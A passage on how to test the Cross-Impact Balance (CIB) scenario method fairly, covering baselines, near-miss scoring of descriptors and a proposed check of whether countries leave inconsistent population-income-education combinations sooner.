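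A random list is also too easy to beat. Most of the world changes slowly, so someone who assumed that almost everything would stay the same might do very well over five or ten years. The fair comparison is with a list of the same length from people who know the subject but don't use a matrix.

Exact matches would be rare in a large study, so a test should score near misses by counting how many descriptors of the closest scenario match the actual future. Longer lists of scenarios have an advantage here too. With ten descriptors of three states each, a single random scenario matches the actual future in 3.3 descriptors on average, while the best of ten random scenarios matches it in 5.7. A CIB list of ten whose best scenario matched in six descriptors would therefore have done little better than chance.

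Even this may be an unfair test of CIB, which is meant to find stable futures, because the world could be passing through an inconsistent combination on the date researchers check. Checking whether consistent combinations last longer than inconsistent ones would test the claim behind the method more directly.

Some existing matrices could support such a test. The one for population, income and education has only 27 scenarios, and countries publish figures for all three descriptors. Researchers could fix the boundaries between low, medium and high in advance, place each country in one of the 27 combinations, and record how long it stayed there. If CIB is right, countries in inconsistent combinations should move sooner, and usually towards the states with higher impact scores. The experts who rated the matrix knew a good deal about past development, so the test should use only years after they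 gave their ratings. It should also allow for population and education changing slowly whatever combination a country is in.
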